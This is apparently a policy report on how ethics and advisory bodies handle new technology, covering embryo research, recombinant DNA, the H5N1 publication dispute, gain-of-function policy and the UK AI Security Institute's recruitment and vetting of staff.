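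In December 2019 the Prime Minister had the CCNE host a pilot committee on digital ethics. The pilot produced nine opinions, on subjects such as facial recognition, chatbots and automated vehicles. The seventh, in 2023, dealt with generative AI. A government decree made the committee permanent on 23 May 2024 (CCNE du Numérique, *Création du C.C.N.E. du Numérique*, 2024), but its president was not announced until February 2025.

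The decree provides for a president and 20 other members. Two are senior judges, six are researchers with digital expertise, and two come from civil society. The other ten have knowledge of digital ethics, and government ministers propose seven of them. The members can choose their own subjects, issue opinions and organise public debates. They have no laboratory, and the decree gives them no access to unreleased AI models. A later Prime Minister could abolish the committee with another decree. The CCNE could also have been abolished by decree in its first 11 years.

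In its press release, the committee calls France the first nation with a national body of this kind for digital technology. That may be wrong, since Denmark set up a Data Ethics Council in 2019.

### Germany's pyramid and the EU AI Act

Germany has had a permanent Ethics Council, with its own act of parliament, since 2007. But the government chose a temporary body, the Data Ethics Commission, for data and algorithms. The commission started work in 2018 with 16 members, mostly scholars and data protection officers, and some people from industry. In October 2019 it delivered a 240-page report with 75 recommendations, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Germany’s data ethics commission releases 75 recommendations with EU-wide application in mind*.

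The commission's main idea was a "criticality pyramid" that sorted algorithmic systems into five levels by their potential for harm. Most systems would sit at the bottom and need no special regulation. Systems with an unacceptable potential for harm would sit at the top, and the government would ban them. A programme that set each person's price based on their personal profile would fall in between, because the commission thought it carried a significant risk.

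Some in industry disliked the plan. CPO Magazine quoted one critic who wanted people to understand algorithms better instead of banning them, but noted that the commission expected to ban very few.

The commission wanted the EU to adopt its scheme (Fortune, 2019). In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI law with four levels of risk. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Criticality of AI systems in their respective application contexts* describes these as ranging from minimal risk, which needs no regulation, to unacceptable risk, which the law would prohibit. The top and bottom levels of the two schemes match almost exactly.

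European officials knew about the German pyramid, because they had described it in their February 2020 white paper on AI, but they did not necessarily copy it. Regulators in other fields had long focused on the greatest risks, and an EU expert group had published ethics guidelines for AI in 2019. The German commission probably made a graded law easier to defend, since a large member state's advisers had asked for one, but the EU might well have adopted something similar anyway.

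This was still an impressive result for a commission that lasted about a year. Its members could propose the levels without testing any software. But grading systems by their use works poorly for a frontier model, which one company may sell to a school, a bank and a weapons laboratory. The EU later added separate rules for general-purpose models.

### The Warnock committee draws a line

The UK government also used a temporary committee to draw moral limits for embryo research. Parliament then created a permanent authority to apply them.

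The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in July 1978, which meant that scientists could observe human embryos in the laboratory. Four years later ministers asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair an inquiry. Her 16-member committee included doctors, lawyers, social workers, a theologian and the developmental biologist Anne McLaren. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* (Cavaliere, 2017) reports that the committee took evidence from about 300 experts and organisations and received 695 letters and submissions from the public.

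The hardest question was how long scientists could keep an embryo alive for research. The Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) describes development as a continuous process in which no stage matters more than another, so the committee had no biological basis for choosing a limit. It still wanted a precise one to calm public anxiety.

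The committee considered several possible time limits for embryo research. Someone who cared only about pain might set the limit a few days before day 22 or 23 after fertilisation, when an early part of the nervous system begins to close. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested 17 days, and the British Medical Association 14. McLaren proposed using the appearance of the primitive streak, a structure that forms at about 15 days and marks roughly the last point at which an embryo can split into twins. The committee settled on 14 days. McLaren could explain what happened on each day, but the members still had to decide which event mattered morally.

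Three of the 16 members opposed any research on embryos, and another four opposed creating embryos for research, so only nine supported everything the majority recommended on the subject.

Critics on both sides called the limit arbitrary, because an embryo hardly changes between 13 and 15 days. They also complained that the committee had avoided saying when an embryo becomes a person. Cavaliere replies that ministers had appointed the committee to keep public trust and find a workable compromise, which didn't require a perfectly consistent theory. Cavaliere seems right about the committee's purpose, although a compromise will not satisfy people who believe that embryo research kills children.

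Parliament put the 14-day limit into law in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. At the time the law barely restricted scientists, because they couldn't keep embryos alive for close to 14 days. Even in 2016 the usual maximum was about seven. That year, teams in Britain and the United States reached 12 or 13 days and then stopped. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* notes that the British team had to obey the law, while elsewhere the limit was an accepted international norm. An American government report had proposed the same limit in 1979.

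Some scientists then asked for an extension. The rule had been in force for 26 years, and anyone who wanted to change it had to persuade Parliament. Agreeing on a limit for the first time in 2016 would have been much harder, with promising experiments already under way.

### An authority to apply the rules

The Warnock committee recommended creating a licensing body and dividing decisions between it and Parliament. Parliament would decide through legislation whether scientists could create embryos for research, because the committee considered this too important to leave to the licensing body. The licensing body would judge less predictable proposals, such as a small test of a drug on embryos, one at a time. It would also keep new techniques under review, since the committee admitted it could not foresee them all.

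The 1990 act created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). Clinics and laboratories need a licence from the HFEA, which also inspects them. In 2024/25 it carried out 88 inspections and found 131 breaches. The year before, it suspended one clinic's licence. A standing committee of scientists and doctors advises it on developments that affect licensing (HFEA, 2026).

A parliamentary committee that reviewed the 1990 act concluded that the act and the HFEA were struggling to keep up with advances in technology, according to an account published by the Progress Educational Trust. The committee thought Warnock's moral foundations were still sound. Parliament amended the act in 2008.

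The HFEA has also survived several proposals to abolish it or merge it with other bodies (Cave, 2023, *The Warnock Report on Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984)*). A minister who wanted to close it would need a new law and someone else to license more than 100,000 fertility treatment cycles a year. About 95% of the HFEA's income comes from fees on the clinics it regulates, so it depends less on the Treasury, but its income now rises and falls with the number of treatments. The CDEI, by contrast, had no statute, no fees and no task whose loss the public would have noticed immediately.

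### Mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria supply a cell with energy and carry a little DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. About one child in 5,000 is born with mutations in this DNA that can cause devastating disease, according to Newcastle Hospitals. Doctors can lower the risk by moving the nuclear DNA, which contains nearly all of a person's genes, from the mother's egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. They do this before fertilisation in maternal spindle transfer and after it in pronuclear transfer. Both methods give the child DNA from three people.

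A Newcastle University team obtained a licence for research on pronuclear transfer in 2005. The 2008 amendment let ministers make regulations to allow such treatment, but nobody could offer it yet. In 2011 the Health Secretary asked the HFEA for expert views on whether the techniques were safe and effective.

The HFEA appointed a small panel of scientists and doctors, who ran no experiments themselves. They read published and unpublished studies, questioned the researchers and listed further experiments they wanted. They revised the list as evidence came in. In 2011 the panel asked for tests of pronuclear transfer in monkeys or other primates, but by 2013 it considered these difficult and unnecessary (HFEA, *Scientific review*, 2016). Its third review, in 2014, reached a cautious verdict, which MRC Harwell, the panel chairman's own research institute, reported under the title *Mitochondrial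 donation 'not unsafe'*.

Ministers asked for a separate review of public attitudes. In 2012 the HFEA held workshops, commissioned a representative survey and ran an open consultation. It reported that people generally supported the techniques but had concerns about safety, the role of the egg donor and regulation. Its ethics and law committee had discussed the subject in 2011.

Parliament made the moral decision in February 2015. MPs approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128 (UK Parliament, *Commons debate statutory instrument on mitochondrial donation*, 2015). Three weeks later, the Lords voted 280 to 48 against a motion to block them (UK Parliament, *Lords discusses mitochondrial donation*, 2015).

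Treatment still could not begin until the HFEA was satisfied that the techniques were safe enough. When the panel met again in 2016, it could not rule out the mother's faulty mitochondrial DNA replacing the donor's in a child. A little of the mother's always travels with the nucleus, usually less than 2% of the total. In most stem cell lines grown from the treated embryos, this share stayed low or disappeared. But three studies found exceptions, in one of eight cell lines, one of five and three of 18. In some of these cells, the mother's mitochondrial DNA replaced almost all of the donor's.

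The panel nevertheless recommended "cautious" use for women who had no better way to have a healthy, genetically related child. Doctors can often screen a patient's embryos and choose one with few mutations, but some women are unlikely to produce any that are suitable. The panel judged the remaining risk acceptable for these women, as long as they understood it. This was partly a moral judgement, because the experiments measured how often the faulty DNA had increased in cells, not how much uncertainty a family should accept. Andy Greenfield, the panel's chairman, also sat on the HFEA board that received the advice, so the scientists were not entirely separate from the decision-makers.

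The board agreed in December 2016. In March 2017 a Newcastle clinic got the first licence, which the HFEA (2017) stressed confirmed only that the clinic was capable of doing the procedure. A second HFEA committee has to approve each patient, and by 1 July 2025 it had approved 35 (HFEA, 2025).

*Mitochondrial Donation in a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025), published that month, reported that 22 women had started or completed pronuclear transfer, with eight live births. (The HFEA gives the number of women as 25.) All eight babies were healthy at birth. Doctors detected no harmful mitochondrial mutations in five. The other three had levels between 5% and 20% in their blood or urine, but these mutations cause disease only above about 80%.

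Three of the children had early health problems, including an abnormal heart rhythm. The Newcastle team does not think the mutations caused them, but eight children are too few to rule out a rare side effect of the procedure. The team will offer check-ups until the children are five. Biopolitical Times' *UK Researchers Announce Eight Babies Born Through Three-Person IVF, but Questions Remain* points out that some of the children were over two when the papers appeared. In 2023 the Guardian had reported births, but not how many.

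Cavaliere has a more basic objection to how Britain approved the treatment. She argues that supporters relied heavily on its benefits to people and its technical feasibility, and that neither should win the argument without more scrutiny. The parliamentary votes partly address this objection, since opponents had a chance to make their case and lost.

Twenty years passed between the research licence and the published results. The HFEA's panel could ask for an experiment and wait for someone to do it, because treatment remained illegal in the meantime. The UK's AI testers have no power to make a developer wait. Embryo research also moves more slowly than AI, so evidence from 2014 was still useful in 2016.

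### What studies of influence have found

For *A survey of national ethics and bioethics committees*, Köhler, Reis and Saxena (2020) contacted 146 national committees early in 2018 and got replies from 87, in 84 countries. Only 35 of the 87 committees had no concerns about their independence. In 2017 the typical committee issued two reports, opinions or recommendations, and 21 committees made no ethics recommendations to their governments.

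The survey relied on committees' own accounts, and those in the most trouble may not have replied, so the true position could be worse. It also measures output more than influence, so a committee whose only report led to a law could appear less effective than one that published ten reports and was ignored.

Schwartz doubts that influence can be measured by counting how often judges, legislators and academics cite a report, because a commission can also draw attention to a subject that officials had neglected. Over 40 years, the US commissions chose to write mostly about research on human subjects and about new biotechnologies, and hardly at all about whether people could afford health care. Schwartz also notes that governments often rejected or ignored the commissions' recommendations. The commissions worked apart from officials, which protected their independence but may have made their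 advice less practical.

Capron thinks a commission's only real power is persuasion, and that unanimity makes it more persuasive. Some members of the President's Commission at first believed that doctors should never withdraw life-sustaining treatment, but changed their minds during the discussions. The resulting report became the commission's most influential with courts and policymakers. The President's Council under George W. Bush chose to set out competing moral positions instead of seeking agreement. Brian and Cook‐Deegan defend this as a service to public debate, even when no policy follows.

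The Warnock report counts against Capron's view, because Parliament acted on it despite three formal dissents. Its recommendations were specific enough to turn into a bill, and doctors were already offering IVF without a law written for it. Perhaps a government that needs a rule soon is more likely to accept a divided committee's advice than a unanimous report on something it can postpone.

Capron's remedy for the United States is a permanent commission that Congress creates and the president appoints, with staggered terms for its members. He served on one of the commissions he praises. Like most writers on the subject, he argues from case histories, which cannot show what a government would have done without the advice. *International Capacity‐Building Initiatives for National Bioethics Committees* summarises interviews with members of European and American committees. The interviewers concluded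 that the committees had paid little attention to new technologies and their effects.

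## How did ethics bodies handle catastrophic risks in biology?

The national commissions mostly dealt with research that might harm a patient, an embryo or a volunteer. A few experiments in biology could in principle harm millions of people, and since the 1970s American officials have repeatedly asked committees to judge them. The members had to estimate the danger of organisms that scientists had only just made or had not made yet, and much of the evidence came from the scientists who wanted to continue the work.

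### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms, and called the result recombinant DNA. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, many of the pioneers were biochemists with less experience than microbiologists in managing biological risks. Some feared that a modified bacterium would escape and cause disease. *Trust in Science* describes a 1974 letter in which a group of scientists called for a temporary ban on two types of experiment. One involved genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, and the other DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer.

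Scientists, lawyers, doctors and journalists met to discuss the ban at Asilomar, California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. Individual scientists organised the meeting, as Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*. The participants lifted part of the ban and sorted experiments into classes by how dangerous they seemed, with stronger containment required for the more dangerous classes. Nobody had measured the danger, so the participants based the classes on informed guesses.

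The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, then used its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee to turn the Asilomar principles into binding rules for the work it paid for. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* explains that NIH relaxed the rules as scientists came to understand the risks better. It removed duplicate reviews, exempted some types of experiment and moved much of the administration out of Washington. Other federal agencies adopted the rules, which also influenced private companies that did not have to follow them.

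By 1982 laboratory work with recombinant DNA had proved generally safe, and the committee was running out of work. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* describes how this standing technical committee then took on the review of proposals to transfer genes into people. The President's Commission, the bioethics body of the early 1980s, had suggested this role for it in the report *Splicing Life*. The committee agreed in April 1983 to help NIH respond, and by January 1984 it had a published plan, under which a subcommittee would examine each proposal before the full committee did.

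This committee had most of what it needed to judge a possible catastrophe. Its scientists understood the experiments and could see risky proposals before anyone carried them out. It had no laboratory but hardly needed one, because hundreds of laboratories working under its rules were producing evidence about safety. It influenced decisions through NIH's funding. It was also lucky that the feared organisms turned out to be much less dangerous than people had thought. But if the fears had been right, starting with strict rules and loosening them later would have been safer than the reverse.

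European governments were less willing to give scientific experts authority as well. In 1976 a committee of the European Molecular Biology Organization compared the American and British rules in detail and left each country to choose between them. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* reports that when an official proposed making this committee western Europe's main adviser on the subject, the UK objected, regarding the committee as only "the repository of scientific and technological wisdom in the area concerned". A separate European body took the leading role in January 1977, and the molecular biologists gave it technical advice.

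The American committee eventually became the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee. The health department terminated it in 2025, along with 74 other advisory committees, according to Public Citizen's *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook*. The rules outlasted the committee, but in August 2026 NIH proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards, including unmodified microbes that cause disease, and would cut paperwork for low-risk research. The draft appears in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), which gave the public until 19 October to respond.

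### Synthetic biology in 2010

In 2010 scientists announced the first self-replicating bacterial cell with a genome assembled from chemically made DNA. President Obama asked his bioethics commission to examine the implications. According to *Regulation of Synthetic Biology*, the commission concluded that the science posed limited risks and justified neither a moratorium nor new federal regulations. The commission also said that the scientists had not created life, because they had put the artificial genome into a living natural cell.

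The commission's guiding principle was "prudent vigilance", which meant that officials should let the research go ahead but keep assessing its risks and benefits before and after a project begins. The commission was more worried about the deliberate release of synthetic organisms, and recommended continually reviewing whether they could multiply in the wild and how to contain them. *Synthetic Biology* argues that this put the commission closer to its critics in civil society than its rejection of a moratorium suggests, since both were concerned about uncertain effects on the environment.

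A panel that holds hearings can handle a question such as whether the new cell counted as artificial life, because the facts were public and any good biologist could explain them. Vigilance is harder for such a panel because it requires someone with technical knowledge to keep watching the field. The commission was temporary, so it could only recommend this monitoring.

Capron thinks commissions reach consensus most easily on topics where their report can be a "final stop", either because people have debated the topic for years or because it is new and not yet controversial. Synthetic biology looked like the second kind in 2010, but no report could be the final stop while the science was still changing. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) classes the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous research. These organisms, which nobody has made,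 would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. The commission could have been right about the bacterial cell of 2010 without saying anything useful about this danger.

The government did not commission a technical study until 2016, when the Defense Department and other agencies asked the National Academies, rather than the ethics commission, how someone might misuse synthetic biology. *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies* describes the study's two stages. The experts first devised a method for ranking threats, based on how usable a technology is, how well it would work as a weapon, what skills and resources an attacker would need, and how far defenders could limit the damage. They then applied the method to the field as it stood and estimated when new vulnerabilities might arise. Others could repeat the assessment as the science advanced,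 which makes it a practical form of the vigilance that the ethics commission had recommended.

### The bird flu papers

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which first met in 2005, advises the US government on legitimate research that others could misuse. In 2007 it proposed a system for overseeing such research. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, the board was still waiting for an official response in late 2011. By then two scientific papers had made the subject urgent.

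Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. The natural virus did not spread easily between people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Fouchier called his version "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. NIH had funded both studies. After the teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, the government asked the board what the journals should do.

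The board had no legal power over the journals. In December 2011 it voted unanimously that neither should publish in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. It wanted the authors to leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. It mainly feared that somebody would use the results as a weapon, and worried less about accidents in laboratories that tried to copy the work. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* quotes its conclusion that "the harm exceeded the benefits of publication". The board's chair said that people with a legitimate need for the details should still get them.

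Scientists disagreed even about how deadly the natural virus was. Laboratories had confirmed 577 human cases by January 2012, and 340 of them (59%) were fatal. The virologist Peter Palese objected that these figures included only people ill enough to go to hospital. If nine mild infections had gone unrecorded for every confirmed case, the same 340 deaths would mean a fatality rate of about 6%. That would still be terrible in a virus that spread like ordinary flu. Board member Michael Osterholm and a colleague replied that blood surveys supported a rate between 30% and 80%. Nobody knew whether the altered viruses would be as deadly as the natural one, or would spread between people as they did between ferrets.

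After a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. A few days later the US government asked the board to review revised versions of the papers, with more information about how well the altered viruses spread. The board met in March and reversed its advice, voting unanimously to publish one paper and 12 to 6 to publish the other, Fouchier's (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

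*One Study, Two Paths* gives two reasons for the change. Most members had come to think that the research was less dangerous than it had first seemed. They had also learned that their first advice was impractical, because no good international system existed for passing the omitted details to people who needed them. Board member Ken Berns said that no agency was willing to take on the job. The lack of a system did not make the papers safer to publish, but it meant that members had to choose between full publication and withholding the details from everyone, including officials who might use them to watch for dangerous mutations in birds.

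Osterholm complained to NIH afterwards that the agenda and choice of speakers at the March meeting had favoured publication. Even with a balanced agenda, the board would have depended on others for its facts. It had the two manuscripts, and members who could understand them, so it did well on access and reasonably well on people. But it had no analysts to estimate the risk independently and no laboratory to check what the researchers said about their viruses. *H5N1* (Ehrlich, 2014) compares the dispute to the parable of the blind men and the elephant, in which each man touches one part of the animal and argues with the others about what it is.

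Shortly after the March meeting, the affair did prompt the government to issue a policy based on the board's 2007 proposal. Funding agencies would look closely at any project that involved one of 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins and was likely to produce one of seven effects, such as making the agent spread more easily. Epstein points out that under this policy, agencies would have looked closely at the bird flu studies when the scientists first applied for money. But the policy applied the same standard to work that might start a pandemic as to work with much milder consequences.

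Meanwhile Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues had agreed in January 2012 to stop this kind of research for 60 days. They kept extending the pause and ended it after a year. As at Asilomar, the scientists imposed the restriction on themselves and decided when to lift it.

### Buying a risk assessment

In 2014 America's leading government laboratories admitted several accidents. Staff had shipped live anthrax bacteria that they believed were dead, found smallpox vials that should have been removed 35 years earlier, and contaminated samples of a mild bird flu with H5N1. None of them involved an artificially enhanced virus, but the accidents showed that even well-run laboratories made dangerous mistakes.

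Scientists disagreed about what to do. The Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic viruses until someone had produced a "quantitative, objective and credible" assessment of the risks and benefits. Scientists for Science, whose members included Fouchier and Kawaoka, answered that the research was essential and that laboratories could do it safely. The group also doubted that anybody could assess the benefits accurately, because research results are often surprising.

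On 17 October 2014 the White House paused funding for certain gain-of-function research, experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties. The pause covered work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals, and was to last until the government had a new policy. NIH hired a company, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits, and asked the biosecurity board for recommendations.

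*Gain-of-Function Research* lists the risks the board told the contractor to examine, which included laboratory accidents, theft by terrorists, misuse of published results, harm to farm animals and economic damage. The board also worried that more such research would spread to laboratories with lower safety standards. It was sensible for the board to choose which harms counted and for the contractor to estimate them.

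Gryphon's report, delivered in April 2016, estimated the risk of accidents only in relative terms, by comparing altered viruses with natural ones. Gryphon could not estimate with any confidence how often an accident would start a pandemic, because too much of the necessary data was missing. Two of the company's scientists later urged governments to pay for basic research on how laboratory accidents happen, in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017).

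The missing data mattered so much because uncertainties multiply. If a pandemic requires that a worker becomes infected, the infection escapes the laboratory, and the outbreak grows beyond control, each step has its own probability. When the lowest and highest plausible values for each probability differ by a factor of ten, the lowest and highest estimates of the overall risk differ by a factor of 1,000. A government would probably allow the research at the bottom of that range and forbid it at the top.

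A relative estimate avoids some of this uncertainty and can show which experiments most need attention, but not whether even the riskiest is acceptable. An experiment ten times as risky as another may pose a negligible or an intolerable risk, depending on how risky the other one is.

In May 2016, the board recommended extra review for any experiment that scientists could reasonably expect to produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent. Earlier policies had relied on lists of named viruses. Epstein calls the new definition a significant advance because it covered any pathogen that ended up dangerous, whatever the scientists had started with. Some researchers objected that they could not know an organism's properties before making it. Epstein replies that it makes no sense to finish an experiment to find out whether anyone should have done it.

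The board also set out eight principles for approving such work. Among other things, they required that the benefits justify the risks, that no safer method be available, and that the project be ethically justifiable. Epstein thinks the most important principle was that the pathogen had to be one that could arise naturally. Otherwise scientists would be studying a disease that could only come from their own laboratory. None of the principles set a numerical limit on risk, so reviewers would still have to decide how much risk was acceptable.

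### From advice to a ban

In January 2017 the White House science office told departments how to set up reviews. The guidance followed most of the board's advice but departed from it by exempting vaccine development and the surveillance of natural viruses. The health department adopted its own procedure in December 2017 and lifted its pause.

The department then reviewed only four projects in seven years. It approved two with changes, funded only the less dangerous part of a third, and rejected the fourth. Epstein says the small number surprised people who had helped write the policy. In one survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create enhanced pathogens of this kind. Some of them may have worked at the same institution or misunderstood the definition, but the reviewers may have missed most of the relevant research.

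Reviewers at the US health department could assess only the research that funding agencies sent them. They did not assess NIH's grant for coronavirus research in Wuhan, because NIH decided that neither the 2014 pause nor the later review procedure applied to it. In July 2021 Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute for infectious diseases, shouted at each other in a Senate hearing over whether the work was gain-of-function research. Paul used the term for any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci used it for work that required the special review. NIH has said that the project could not have produced the virus that causes COVID-19. Epstein thinks NIH was entitled to decide as it did about the grant, given how much judgement the rules required.

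The biosecurity board reviewed the policy again and reported in March 2023. It recommended extending the policy to moderately dangerous pathogens and removing the exemptions for vaccines and surveillance. A new policy in May 2024 largely followed this advice. The board had not asked officials to drop the principle against creating pathogens that would otherwise be unlikely to cause a pandemic, but they did, and Epstein finds the omission hard to explain.

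That policy never took effect. It was due to start on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump ordered the science office to revise or replace it within 120 days (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). In September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadline had passed without a new policy and that NIH still appeared to be funding risky work on viruses.

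The replacement arrived on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, which it defines by seven possible outcomes and the potential for serious harm to society. Projects that might fall under the ban go to a single review body, which advises the funding agency. The government gave the agencies until 18 October to set up this body and told them to include experts in biology, security, public health and ethics. The reviewers may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists declare that their work is not dangerous, which could help catch research that nobody refers for review.

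CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology fears the new policy's broad definitions will stop work needed to prepare for outbreaks. The society's chief strategy officer would rather spend money on safer facilities and training. The policy states that the benefits of some research never outweigh its risks, a judgement that Gryphon's figures could not have settled. But a footnote tells readers to weigh the value of possible medical treatments, so reviewers will face much the same question as before.

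Others had wanted a more independent reviewer. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) proposed a separate public authority for the life sciences. In March 2025, members of Congress introduced two bills for an independent board to approve funding for high-risk projects, according to GAO, Congress's auditing office. Under the July 2026 policy, the agencies that fund the research also set up the body that reviews it, and they can reject its advice. The policy does not cover research with no federal support, although the government says it will explore ways to cover it.

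### When bought-in analysis helped

The biosecurity board did better in 2016 than in 2011. It had Gryphon's systematic comparison of the risks, and it produced a definition that officials could apply to viruses nobody had thought of yet. Gryphon does not deserve all the credit, because the board also had much more time and heard from the public and two international meetings. Gryphon could organise existing evidence but could not supply accident data that nobody had collected. Its work also ended with a report, whereas the recombinant DNA committee went on meeting for decades and could change its rules as laboratories learned more.

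A body that hires an analyst also needs to be able to keep asking questions. The law requires the biosecurity board to exist, but according to NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, it costs $147,127 a year to run, plus a fifth of one employee's time. The page lists five voting members of a possible 25, and no meeting since November 2024. NIH has nevertheless asked the board to recommend ways to test whether AI models could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. The July 2026 policy does not mention the board, and instead calls for the White House science office to convene a group of officials to monitor AI in biology.

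## How did the UK build a government body able to test frontier AI?

The British government hired its AI analysts directly, whereas the American biosecurity board bought its risk estimates from outside. In April 2026 the UK institute published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. No other government body outside the United States had access to the model for safety testing.

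### Why ministers started again

Rishi Sunak, the Prime Minister who created the institute, traces it to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He told the New York Times that they said AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them, with profound implications for government, jobs and national security. They persuaded him that the danger was serious, but he also thought that companies should not "mark their own homework" and wanted the government to check them.

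The Frontier AI Taskforce began work in 2023 with a budget of £100 million. That November, Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit. The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, says it was "originally called" the taskforce. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, helped to found the organisation and now chairs it. The institute says the government launched it because acting responsibly on AI requires technical expertise at the heart of government.

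These accounts explain why ministers wanted testers, but not why they put them outside the CDEI. Neither Sunak's interview nor the institute's history mentions the CDEI, so the reason has to be inferred. By 2023 the CDEI was a policy delivery team with no testers, so getting it to test frontier models would have meant replacing most of its staff and changing its purpose. A new unit also gave Sunak something to announce at a summit.

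There was a case for enlarging the CDEI. Its original terms of reference included horizon-scanning for new AI technologies, and an enlarged body would have let testers work with people experienced in consulting the public. Ministers may have considered and rejected this option, or it may never have come up.

### Paying people who could work for the companies

A government that wants to test frontier models has to recruit from the small group of people who build them. The institute pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, according to The Star. Many turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads a team that attacks models' safeguards, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

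The institute divides technical salaries into a base salary and a "technical talent allowance". According to its careers page, the allowance is a civil service term for part of a person's normal pay, which they can spend as they like. The page gives no general pay scale because each job advert sets out its own package. The £145,000 figure is therefore a guide to the maximum and gives little indication of what a typical researcher earns.

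The AI Security Institute also pays 28.97% of base salary into a pension. For a researcher who earns £60,000 in base salary and a £40,000 allowance, that is £17,382 a year. If the full £100,000 were base salary, it would be £28,970. Even the smaller sum is generous, but it may do little to attract a 25-year-old who could get shares in an AI company instead.

To compete with the companies for staff, the institute promises research without pressure to build a product, chances to publish, and direct influence on how governments handle AI. Its staff also get to work on unreleased models from several developers, whereas a company's researchers normally see only their own employer's.

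Some of the institute's leaders gave up much more than a higher salary. Hogarth was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 The Star expected it to reach $900 billion soon. Hogarth called the decision "expensive" but right.

A less obvious drawback of appealing to people's sense of mission is that it attracts those who already think the danger is great. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist until some time in the second half of 2026, put the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%. He may be right, and a body with no worried scientists would be odd. But a government that hires mostly by mission should expect its testers to lean towards concern and should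 want them to publish methods that a more sceptical expert could check.

### Where the staff come from

By mid-2026 the institute's senior staff had an unusual mix of backgrounds for the civil service. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led the governance team at OpenAI. Irving and the research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, had been chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. The advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*.

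Recruiting people with rare technical skills meant loosening some of the government's normal hiring practices. Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at the institute, described the obstacles in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. He thinks such people can be harder to identify with standardised interview panels and name-blind recruitment, in which selectors do not know who the applicant is. In a young field with a few hundred serious researchers, a candidate's best credential may be a well-known paper, and hiding the name can hide the paper too. But the same rules guard against favouritism, a real danger when many applicants and interviewers know each other.

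The institute has tried to make hiring somewhat less rigid while keeping the safeguards. It piloted "Class Approvals", which Wallich says allowed faster hiring with the usual interview and oversight standards. Technical applicants send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests, such as a take-home coding exercise, and then have two to four interviews. Interviews for non-technical jobs follow civil service requirements, but candidates do not have to answer in a set format.

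Wallich also says that rigid promotion structures in the UK public sector can frustrate staff. The institute partly addresses this by promising talented people responsibility for important problems early in their careers. That gives ambitious researchers more interesting work but doesn't change the rules on grades. The allowance may also help, if it lets managers raise specialists' pay without promoting them into management.

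Wallich's evidence comes from experience, and he no longer works for the UK institute. He now manages a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers at the Constellation Institute, an American non-profit, so he has a professional interest in drawing attention to hiring problems. But the UK institute's own rules support his next complaint, about security clearance.

### Foreign researchers and official secrets

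The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and can sponsor visas. For other jobs, applicants must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for example by having Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain in the UK or EU settled status. The wider eligibility for technical jobs matters because many frontier AI researchers come from countries, such as the US and China, whose citizens don't automatically meet those rules.

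Clearance is harder to get than a visa. Of the three levels of national security vetting that the AI Security Institute lists, the lower two usually require at least two years of recent UK residence, and the highest, Developed Vetting, usually requires ten. An American who arrived in London in December 2026 could start testing models almost at once, but would normally have to wait until late 2028 for Security Clearance and until late 2036 for Developed Vetting.

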